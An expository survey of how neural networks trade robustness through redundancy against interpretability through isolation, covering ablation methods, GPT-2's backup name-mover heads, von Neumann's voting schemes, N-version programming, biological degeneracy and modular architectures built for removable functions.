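# Robustness through redundancy and interpretability through isolation in modular neural networks

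## How a neural network can spread its work or separate it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. No one assigns jobs to the network's parts. Training may leave several parts able to do the same job, so that none of them is individually necessary, which is called redundancy. It may instead leave a job with a few parts that do little else, which is called isolation. Real networks contain both, along with many intermediate cases.

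Redundancy makes a network more robust, because it can lose one part and keep working, but it also makes the network harder to interpret. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, often learn what a part does by removing it and seeing what breaks. If another part compensates for the loss, nothing breaks, and the removed part seems to do nothing. An isolated part is much easier to find this way, but it may also be a single point of failure. This is why researchers are interested in modular networks, which divide their parts into groups with separate jobs, but worry that the division could make them less robust.

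### Components and the stream they share

Much of the evidence concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, simple units that process each token separately. A component is any part that one can change on its own, such as a neuron, a head or a whole layer. In some designs, the components also include experts, which are parallel sub-networks, and each token goes to only a few of them.

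What ties the components together is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a running sum of the original token's numbers and everything the layers have added so far. The stream does no computing of its own. Each layer reads from it and adds a result back, and the heads within a layer work independently of one another. If $x$ is the stream entering a layer and $h_1(x), \dots, h_n(x)$ are the outputs of its heads, the stream after attention is

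$$x' = x + h_1(x) + \dots + h_n(x).$$

Because the components' contributions are added together, removing one means dropping its term from the sum. Every later layer then reads the altered sum and may produce a different output. Ablation, the removal of a component's contribution to see what changes, therefore measures the combined effect of losing the component and how the rest of the network responds to its absence.

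### Who gets the drink

One small task has become the standard example of this. In the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to ...", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, performs this task, called indirect object identification. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

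Their main measure was the logit difference: the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, before the scores become probabilities. Over 100,000 such prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name came out ahead 99.3% of the time. (These figures go with a set of prompts and a way of scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model.)

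A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this. A circuit is a set of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others use that signal to steer attention away from it. Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues fed names directly through each head's weights. For the three name movers, the input name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads do the opposite, lowering the score of the name they attend to and therefore of the right answer.

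### Three ways to take a component out

Something has to stand where the component's output stood, and the choice affects the result.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero. This is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and need not be a component's neutral setting. Later components may depend on a head's average output as if it were a constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that, because components share a stream, zeroing even an irrelevant head can push later, relevant components into states they do not normally enter.

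Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. The average keeps whatever is constant across that set and removes whatever varies, so the choice of set determines what information is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same sentence templates but three unrelated names. If they had averaged over the ordinary prompts, the average would still have contained the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs.

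Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses "resample" when the other input is drawn at random and "counterfactual" when it is deliberately matched, while other work uses "resample" for both. A matched input, such as the same sentence with the names' roles swapped, can do more harm than a zero or an average because it supplies evidence for the wrong answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this greater harm in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, though all three methods identified the same groups of neurons as mattering more.

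The choice between zero and mean ablation makes little difference in some models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under each method and found correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in most of the models tested, whose average activations are close to zero anyway. In GPT-2, average activations are often not close to zero, and the correlation was 0.541. Any ablation result from GPT-2 should therefore be reported with the method used.

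### Three heads and their eight backups

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers by mean ablation, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal with their own prompts and method, and the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. In both cases the model could still name Mary without the heads that normally do it.

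Wang and colleagues identified the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the output and called them backup name movers. A backup is a component that matters little in the intact network but more once another component has been removed. When the remaining components change in ways that offset part of the damage without retraining, researchers call this self-repair or the Hydra effect. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but they did not test this.

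One of the two heads that write against the right answer might act as a counterweight, opposing the name movers less when they weaken. The output would then partly recover without a backup head taking over. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) returned to this circuit to examine that possibility, partly because earlier researchers had already assigned each head its role.

### Copies, alternatives, thin spreading and isolation

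"The function is distributed" can describe several quite different arrangements, and the drink example is only one of them.

The simplest form of redundancy is a set of identical copies. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites work by Doimo and colleagues in which wide networks formed groups of neurons with nearly the same activity. Any neuron in such a group can replace any other on every input.

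Degeneracy is a term from biology for components that are interchangeable under some conditions and do distinct things under others (Whitacre, 2010, *Degeneracy*). *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* illustrates this with boats, where sails and oars are degenerate but twin engines are copies. The eight backup heads are degenerate too. In the intact model, four of them behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, one prefers the first "John", and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses. Heads that look spare on this task may therefore do other work elsewhere, and deleting them could damage that work.

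Whole circuits can be degenerate too, with different connections performing the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but the connections specific to one frequency range mostly helped on the others too.

In thin spreading, many components each supply a small share of one function, and none can substitute for another. Removing one does little harm because its share is small. Removing several should do harm roughly equal to the sum of the separate losses, whereas with backups the joint loss should be well above that sum. Gong and colleagues found the pattern expected with backups in GPT-2 small, where removing the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven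 separate removals added together. This test can distinguish thin spreading from backups where single ablations cannot, but it is not conclusive, because a network's response to damage may not be proportional even without backups.

The extreme case of separation is an isolated part. Removing it does a lot of harm to the function it is thought to serve (on-target damage) and little harm to anything else (off-target damage). *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five chosen heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its performance by about 41% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, and by about 1% on general tasks. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%, with wide variation. Even in this case, whether the chosen heads count as isolated depends on how the function is defined, because zeroing them also lowered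 performance on plain arithmetic by 60%.

Neither the task nor the accuracy determines whether a network spreads its work or separates it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, examined training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. They replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads with those from another prompt and looked for the smallest set of heads that made the answer follow the swap more than 90% of the time. One head was enough in one run and five were needed in another, though the two models scored 99% and 97% on the task.

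### Modular wiring and modular work

A designer might isolate functions by building the separation into the network's wiring. A network has structural modularity when its connections form groups with few links between them. It has functional modularity when its groups divide the labour, so that damaging one harms that group's function and spares the others. Neuroscientists ask for a double dissociation, in which damaging either of two groups harms only that group's function.

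Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether the wiring brings the division of labour with it. They built a network from two modules of 100 neurons, each densely connected inside, and showed each module its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. A module therefore needs only one bit from its neighbour, odd or even, and can otherwise mind its own digit. With a fraction $p$ of the possible links between modules in place, the usual measure of structural modularity is

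$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

which runs from 0 for a fully connected network to 0.5 for two separate ones. On two of their three measures, specialization began to rise only once $Q$ passed 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the cross-links left. On the third it rose earlier but stayed modest until about 0.4. At $Q = 0.35$, which looks very modular on a wiring diagram, the modules could have almost no division of labour.

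This is because one per cent of the cross-links is still a hundred connections in each direction, far more than one bit requires, and the training did not penalise the modules for using them. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) found the same weak specialization with modules of 25 neurons. Specialization increased when neurons and links were scarce, but strong correlation between the two digits prevented it.

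A mechanism for choosing between modules does not fix this by itself. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models on artificial data that followed known rules, with one module available per rule. Models did best when the experimenters assigned each module its rule. When the assignment had to be learned during training, some modules went unused while others covered two rules, and the problem grew with the number of rules.

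A network can also develop separate functions without separate wiring. In *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026), a suitable training objective alone produced functional modularity in a fully connected network, though separate wiring improved on it. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), Saha, Bergen and Khosla looked for two unrelated tasks inside a small recurrent network in which most neurons contributed about equally to both. Removing sets of neurons gave no double dissociation (a score of 0.00). Removing subspaces, which are patterns of joint activity across many neurons, gave scores of 0.37 to 0.47, depending on how freely the method could choose the patterns. A researcher can therefore selectively remove a function even when it is spread over most of a network's neurons.

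### Robust against what

"Robust" needs the same care, because at least four properties go by the name.

A network is robust to internal damage if it keeps working when components fail or are ablated. It is robust to compression if it keeps working after an engineer makes it smaller, for instance by pruning weights. The two are related, but an engineer chooses which parts to prune, not which parts fail. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) also finds that single-pass pruning methods expose only part of a network's redundancy.

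The other two kinds leave the network intact and change its inputs. The inputs may be corrupted, by noise or by an adversary trying to cause errors, or they may be sound but unlike the training data. Mittal and colleagues tested this last kind by widening the range of the input numbers or changing the length of the sequences. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) tested it by training and testing on non-overlapping patches of the input range.

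GPT-2 small performs almost as well without its three name movers, but a small change to the prompt can mislead it. The circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues inserted a harmless sentence that repeated the other name too. Between the trip to the store and the gift, the prompt now mentioned that Mary had enjoyed her day. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The eight backups did not prevent them because they all depend on the same misleading signal.

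In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) trained a small transformer in which removing a head has larger and more specific effects than in a control model. Kerce wrote in the discussion section that the control's entangled routing "may provide robustness through redundancy", and that exchanging this redundancy for interpretability is "a fundamental tradeoff". The experiments measured the effects of removing heads but did not test compression, corrupted inputs or unfamiliar data, and Kerce did not specify which kind of robustness was meant. The trade-off is a hypothesis, and it could hold for one kind of robustness but not another.

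## The case for redundancy as protection against error

Kerce's remark that entangled routing may protect a network reflects an idea much older than transformers. In his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that each fail occasionally. He proposed doing everything several times, and he explained both what this redundancy can do for a system and what it requires.

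Without protection, errors accumulate. One of von Neumann's examples is a memory cell that holds a single bit by passing it back to itself, with a probability $\varepsilon$ of flipping it on each pass. Each pass multiplies the cell's advantage over a coin toss by $1-2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a bit that starts out correct has a 0.57 probability of being correct after a hundred passes.

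### Three copies and a vote

The simplest remedy is to build three copies of the machine, feed them the same input and accept whatever at least two of them output. Suppose each copy is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. All three are right with probability $p^3$. Exactly two are right in three possible ways, each with probability $p^2(1-p)$. The vote is therefore right with probability

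$$R = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

At $p = 0.9$ this gives $R = 0.972$, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. At $p = 0.4$ it gives $R = 0.352$, which is worse than a single copy. The gain from voting is $R - p = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which changes sign at $p = 1/2$. Voting on yes-or-no outputs therefore helps only if the parts are right more than half the time.

The voter can fail too. If it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ and each copy with probability $\eta$, the error rate after the vote is

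$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

Von Neumann showed that repeated voting keeps errors under control only if the voter's error rate $\varepsilon$ is below one sixth, and that a voter with an 8% error rate leaves the system with an error rate of about 10%. These figures apply only when the voter's three inputs should always agree. For arbitrary machines, his construction needed parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time. It also tripled the hardware with each step, so a calculation 160 steps deep would multiply the number of parts by more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

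Von Neumann also had a scheme that needed fewer components, called multiplexing, which carries each signal on a large bundle of lines and reads the bundle as "yes" if nearly all its lines are active. After each operation, majority votes among groups of three lines bring a slightly degraded bundle closer to unanimity. The bundles needed about 20,000 lines each, which von Neumann thought impractical for the machinery of the day but not unreasonable for a brain. Multiplexing also looks more like a neural network, where many signals combine and no single voter decides the result. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of neural network theory, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

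### Twenty-seven programs

The formula for $R$ multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the copies fail independently. Suppose each copy is still right 90% of the time, but half of its failures come from a cause that makes all three fail at once. The vote is then wrong 5.8% of the time instead of 2.8%. If every failure has such a cause, voting does not reduce the error rate. Von Neumann's bundles needed shuffling between operations because three lines that split off from one source all carry the same error.

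Software engineers later relied heavily on independence in N-version programming, where separate teams write versions of the same program and a voter compares the outputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson directly tested the assumption that such versions fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 acceptance tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared faults. The programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

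Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer at limited numerical precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot 180 degrees. Programs with the same fault did not always fail together. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but only eight coincident failures.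 Among the programs that overlooked 180 degrees, one failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed in all 37 of those cases. Common background does not explain the shared faults very well, since they occurred across both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

They cautioned that the result came from one small application and meant that voting might help less than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) supports both points. It repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the same specification, and found 429 coincident failures among 48 programs, against 115 expected. Two-out-of-three voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. If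 the failures had been independent, the average for three programs would have been below one, so almost all the failures that remained after voting were common-cause failures.

More testing will not necessarily show whether a system's redundant components fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot confirm this independence at the very high reliabilities life-critical software requires.

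### Independence inside one network

The components of a neural network are less likely to fail independently than the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students, because they learn from the same data, at the same time, under a single measure of error. Experiments on programs with a common origin give some idea of how much this weakens the protection from redundancy. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Majority voting among groups of five programs achieved 44% of the gain that would be available if the programs failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from one model, it achieved less than 30%.

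This is only an analogy, because a head or a neuron does not usually produce a complete answer for others to outvote. Because components add their outputs together, the closest counterpart to a vote is an average. If $n$ components each estimate the same quantity, with error variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between any two errors, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

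A hundred components reduce the variance a hundredfold if their errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), but only a little more than threefold if $\rho = 0.3$. In the second case, adding more components, however many, would reduce the variance little further.

Joint training can also make components' errors negatively correlated, because one component may learn to cancel another's mistakes. The intact network then performs better than it would if the errors were independent. But such a pair is fragile, because if one component is removed, the other keeps correcting for errors that no longer occur.

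Whether redundancy helps depends on the cause of the failure. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991) notes that in computers, physical wear affects duplicate pieces of hardware independently, while design faults may affect every copy at once. A faulty memory chip or a researcher's ablation is like wear. It affects one component and leaves the others' weights unchanged, however similar their training, so redundancy has a good chance of helping. A mistaken rule learned from the data is a design fault, so every component may share it. GPT-2 small's backups could therefore make up for the ablation but not for the misleading prompt.

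The separation is incomplete even with outside damage, because components in later layers read a stream that the damage has altered. This doesn't affect backups in the same layer as the lost component, but it may affect backups in later layers. The case for redundancy is strongest for internal damage, but even then it depends on components that keep working when their inputs change.

### Copies and substitutes in living things

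When geneticists delete a gene, the organism often carries on with little change. One explanation is that it has a spare copy of the gene. In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), Edelman and Gally argued that degeneracy, in which different structures perform the same function, is far more widespread than such duplication. In the genetic code, for example, several triplets of bases specify the same amino acid, and in the immune system, different antibodies bind the same target. They held that degeneracy is both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it, since selection acts on what parts do and can preserve many different ways of doing it.

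Tononi, Sporns and Edelman had already proposed a way to tell degeneracy from plain redundancy, in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999). They inject noise into a set of units $S$ and measure how much information about that noise reaches the output $O$. Call this $I(S;O)$, and let $X$ be the whole system of $n$ units. Redundancy is the amount by which the units' separate effects exceed their effect as a whole:

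$$\text{Red} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\{i\};O) - I(X;O).$$

If every unit affects the output in its own way, the separate effects add up to the total and redundancy is zero. If the units overlap, the sum counts the same information several times. Degeneracy looks at subsets of every size $k$, and compares their average effect with the share they would have if effects simply grew in proportion to size:

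$$\text{Deg} = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\langle I(S_k;O)\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,I(X;O)\right].$$

In their simulations, degeneracy was low when units acted independently, because no subset did more than its share. It was also low when units could only do the same thing, because the whole system could then convey little information. It was high when units had some effects in common and some of their own.

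Degenerate parts, which differ from each other but can produce the same result, may not fail under the same conditions, whereas identical copies share every weakness. They also do other work when they aren't needed as backups, which suggests where the extra capacity comes from. In *Distributed robustness versus redundancy as causes of mutational robustness* (2005), the biologist Andreas Wagner distinguished spare copies of a gene from distributed robustness, in which many different parts contribute to a function and the system as a whole absorbs a loss. He judged distributed robustness to be at least as important, based on large-scale gene deletions and the way duplicate genes diverge in function. Others dispute this for yeast, as *Mutational Robustness of Gene Regulatory Networks* (2012) notes.

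Simulations give a more specific reason to prefer different parts over copies. *Networked buffering* (2010) removed genes from two kinds of model protein systems, one built from identical copies and the other, called degenerate, from proteins with partly overlapping functions. The degenerate systems tolerated more gene removals. This advantage disappeared when only proteins directly related to the lost function could adjust. Much of it had come from chains of reassignment, in which one protein took over the lost function and others took over that protein's previous function.

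A neural network with fixed weights can do something similar only if its components respond differently when the stream changes, as GPT-2 small's backups do. Brain lesions can cause damage similar to the excess damage that Gong and colleagues measured after joint removals. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) attributes this effect of lesions to degeneracy.

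### What training might do to create spares

Dropout is the most direct route to redundancy because it deliberately damages the network during training. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues described it in *Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting* (2014). At each training step, it keeps each unit it applies to with probability $q$ and silences it otherwise. They aimed to improve performance on new data, but dropout also protects the network against damage.

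A small calculation shows why dropout favours spreading a job. Suppose a single unit supplies a signal of size $s$, and the procedure divides kept outputs by $q$ so that their average stays the same. The random silencing then adds noise with variance

$$\frac{1-q}{q}\,s^2.$$

If $n$ units each supply $s/n$ of a signal $s$, and dropout zeroes them independently, the variance of their sum is $n$ times smaller than if one unit supplied the whole signal. When each unit is kept with probability $q = 0.9$, the standard deviation of the noise is a third of the signal's size with one unit and a ninth with nine. Where this noise raises the training loss, gradient descent will tend to reduce it by spreading the signal across more units. Dropout's random number generator also makes the units' failures independent, which the failures of Knight and Leveson's programs were not.

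This calculation does not show that dropout alone can explain backups. It favours thin spreading, in which every unit contributes in the intact network, but does not cover heads that become important only after another component is lost. Dropout is not necessary for backups either, since *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports compensation after ablations in language models trained without it.

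Residual connections offer a second route. In an older design each layer's output is the only input to the next, so removing a layer breaks the chain. For two blocks of layers with residual connections,

$$y = x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big).$$

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) points out that a signal can pass through each residual block or skip it, so a network with $n$ blocks contains $2^n$ routes. Deleting one block leaves half of them. In a 110-layer image classifier, deleting almost any single block barely changed the error rate, and deleting more made it rise smoothly. Deleting a layer from a classifier without residual connections reduced its accuracy to chance.

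"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" treats the gradual decline in performance as blocks are deleted as evidence that a residual network behaves like a collection of shallower networks whose outputs combine. The deletions are good evidence that the network does not depend on an unbroken chain of blocks, but the word "ensemble" suggests more independence than the design provides. The routes through the network share blocks, so deleting one block disables half of the routes at once. The sum also splits into separate routes only if the blocks are linear, which they are not. Performance would also decline gradually if each block made its own small adjustment and no other block could replace it.

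Excess width can produce redundancy without any special training technique. Suppose two components receive the same input $x$ and contribute $w_1x + w_2x$ to the output. The gradients with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ are equal, so both weights change by the same amount at every step. If they start near zero, each component ends up doing about half of the work. The loss doesn't require a second component, but the second gets a share because changing its weight also reduces the loss. Removing it still removes about half of the signal, but a classifier may keep choosing the right answer as long as the remaining half outweighs the alternatives.

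Multiplying weights across layers can upset this even split, because a component that starts slightly ahead may learn faster and take over most of the function. Small initial differences could therefore concentrate the function in one run and spread it across components in another, which would fit the training runs that He and colleagues compared.

### Early removals of heads and layers

Before researchers looked for backups, they found that transformers could lose many parts and still work well. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) removed the 96 encoder heads of a translation model one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly in the statistical sense, and half of those improved it. When heads were removed cumulatively, however, the model could lose only about 20% of them before quality noticeably fell. BERT, a language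 model for classifying and comparing texts, could lose about 40%.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues went much further the same year in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads in another translation model. The model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. However, they kept training the model as they removed heads, so the remaining heads could adjust. The result is excellent evidence that a smaller model can translate nearly as well, but much weaker evidence that the original model could have kept working well after suddenly losing those 38 heads.

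In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues found that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, also tolerate the removal of almost any single layer. The later layers played an important part in classification even though their outputs were highly correlated with each other, so similar activity is not enough to show that one layer can stand in for another.

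Removing a head may have little effect because the head did little or because backup heads took over its work. In 2019, the first explanation was the natural one. Ay and Krakauer (2006) had already proposed separate measures for biological networks, one for a node's causal contribution to the working network and another for how much the network's function changes when the node is removed. GPT-2 small's name movers contribute a lot, but removing them has little effect. The early experiments measured only the effect of removal, so they show how much a model can lose, but not how much the lost parts contributed.

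### Damage that training never contained

The argument so far does not explain why training would produce this protection. Without dropout, training never removes a component, so gradient descent adjusts each weight using only the error of the intact network. A head that had no effect unless another failed would receive no updates that made it a better substitute. If protection against ablation exists anyway, it must have some cause other than its usefulness after ablation.

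Evolutionary biologists face nearly the same problem. Theory suggests that natural selection can directly favour resistance to mutations only under limited conditions, whereas resistance to a changing environment is useful immediately. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* (2010) examined data on deletions of nearly all non-essential yeast genes. Deletions that made cells more sensitive to one kind of disturbance generally made them more sensitive to the others too. Resistance to mutations may therefore have evolved as a by-product of selection for coping with the environment.

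Variation in a neural network's inputs can encourage redundancy during training. An attention head may fail to find the right name in an unusually structured sentence even when its weights are intact, and training then rewards any other head that can supply the name. Ablating a head may affect the later layers in much the same way as one of those sentences. *The Generalist Brain Module*, a 2025 review by Kvalsund and Lepperød, describes a related effect in robots controlled by many copies of one small network. Because the copies learn to work in many positions on the body, a robot may recover function after losing a limb, with the module at the stump taking on a new role.

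This seems the best reply for heads like GPT-2 small's backups, which have discernible behavior of their own in the intact model. If it is right, a backup should contribute noticeably on some ordinary inputs, particularly those where the usual heads perform badly, and experiments could check this. A head that never contributes to the intact model's output on realistic inputs but still takes over after an ablation would be evidence against it.

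The parallel with yeast has limits, since a correlation between kinds of robustness in cells does not establish the same correlation in transformers.

Protection may also arise without a purpose. Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Mechanisms of mutational robustness in transcriptional regulation*, allow that robustness in gene regulation can be an adaptation, a by-product of other adaptations, or a result of physical principles and non-adaptive forces. The two weights that share a function because they receive the same gradient are an example of the last. If this is the main source of redundancy, wider networks should tolerate more damage even when they are trained on uniform data without dropout. If varied inputs are the main source, making the data more uniform should remove much of the protection in networks of the same width.

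## The case for isolated components, and architectures built to have them

Redundancy in a trained network, whatever its source, makes it harder to work out what any one component does. Supporters of isolation want networks in which removing a component disrupts one specific function and leaves the others intact. Researchers could then test a component with a single intervention, edit it with few side effects, and check each other's claims about it.

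*Superposition Without Interference* (2026) describes this ideal using the principle from causality research that a complex system consists of modules that do not influence one another. In a language model, changing the internal feature for a concept should then change only the matching behaviour. The paper adds that features often fall short of this because those that point in similar directions in the residual stream interfere, so adjusting one also changes the influence of others.

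Isolation would also save a great deal of testing. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which makes 10,296 possible pairs and 487,344 possible triples, and the three name movers are just one of those triples. Write $D(S)$ for the damage from removing a set of components $S$. If $A$ and $B$ are groups that do not interact,

$$D(A \cup B) = D(A) + D(B),$$

so a researcher can test each group alone and add the results. Backups break this rule, as Gong and colleagues' joint removals in GPT-2 small showed.

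*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a strict test for explanations. Its method divides a network's weights into pieces and looks for the few that matter on a given input. Removing any combination of the other pieces, in whole or in part, must then leave the output intact. If two heads back each other up, an explanation that omits both would pass a test that removes them one at a time, but it would fail this one. The paper argues that a network without modularity could not be divided into separable functional units. This kind of modularity is less demanding than full isolation, because a component may have several jobs as long as it is idle on the inputs where the explanation omits it.

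### Watches, rooms and nearly separate parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) gave a general reason to expect that separable systems are easier to understand. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and poor insulation between the cubicles within each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in each room reach nearly the same temperature after several hours, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature.

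Simon drew two general propositions from such cases. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building's temperature. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of difference. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large values of $r_{ij}$ form square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than a small number $\varepsilon$.

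In a network with this property, ablating a component would strongly disturb its own module and barely disturb the others. The condition depends on how strongly components interact, not on how many connections they have, so Béna and Goodman's networks could look modular on a wiring diagram without their modules specialising in different tasks. Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems meet the condition, though he thought that many natural ones do. He left open whether we understand the world because it has this structure, or notice this structure because we miss everything else. Interpretability researchers have the same problem, since methods that look for separable parts may miss whatever isn't separable.

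Separation can also confine damage. Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so an interruption costs him only the piece in his hands. If each step has a probability $p$ of interruption, the average number of steps needed to finish an assembly of $n$ parts is

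$$T(n) = \frac{(1-p)^{-n} - 1}{p}.$$

At $p = 0.01$, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies, but each takes fewer than eleven steps on average, about 1,170 in all. That makes him roughly 2,000 times faster. (Simon's own rougher estimate was 4,000.)

However, the parable is about building a watch, and a finished watch with a missing subassembly does not keep time. Isolation keeps a failure from spreading, but it doesn't restore the function that failed. A network with isolated functions might lose the ability to do arithmetic but keep its grammar, while a redundant one might keep both until enough components had failed.

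Components can be both redundant and isolated. Von Neumann's three voting machines are redundant, and the vote works best if they are isolated from one another. A researcher who knows that there are three copies can remove all of them and see what breaks. Redundancy makes a network harder to interpret when nobody designed or recorded it.

### Modules made for removal

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, provide the strongest evidence that engineers can remove a function with little side effect. They wanted a single model that could offer, say, virology to trusted users and withhold it from others. Their method, called GRAM, adds several small modules to each layer of a transformer, alongside a large core that is always on. If $E_1$ is the core and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the modules, their combined output is

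$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off.

The label on each training text determines which parts of the network it updates. Virology text runs through the core and the virology module, always updating the module but only sometimes updating the core. General text always updates the core, usually with the modules off and sometimes with a random one on, so the core learns to work either way. To remove virology after training, an engineer sets the virology module's $m_i$ to zero.

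Roland and colleagues scored performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to do equally well. A small model trained on children's stories scored 0.95 on special topics whose modules were on and 0.94 on general stories. With only the module for alien encounters on, it scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines. A model that had never seen the deadline stories scored 0.65 on them, so removing the deadline module was about as effective as never teaching the topic. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, models with a module removed still performed similarly to models trained without that topic. The method did reduce general performance, and a version with up to 20 special topics scored about 0.88 on general stories.

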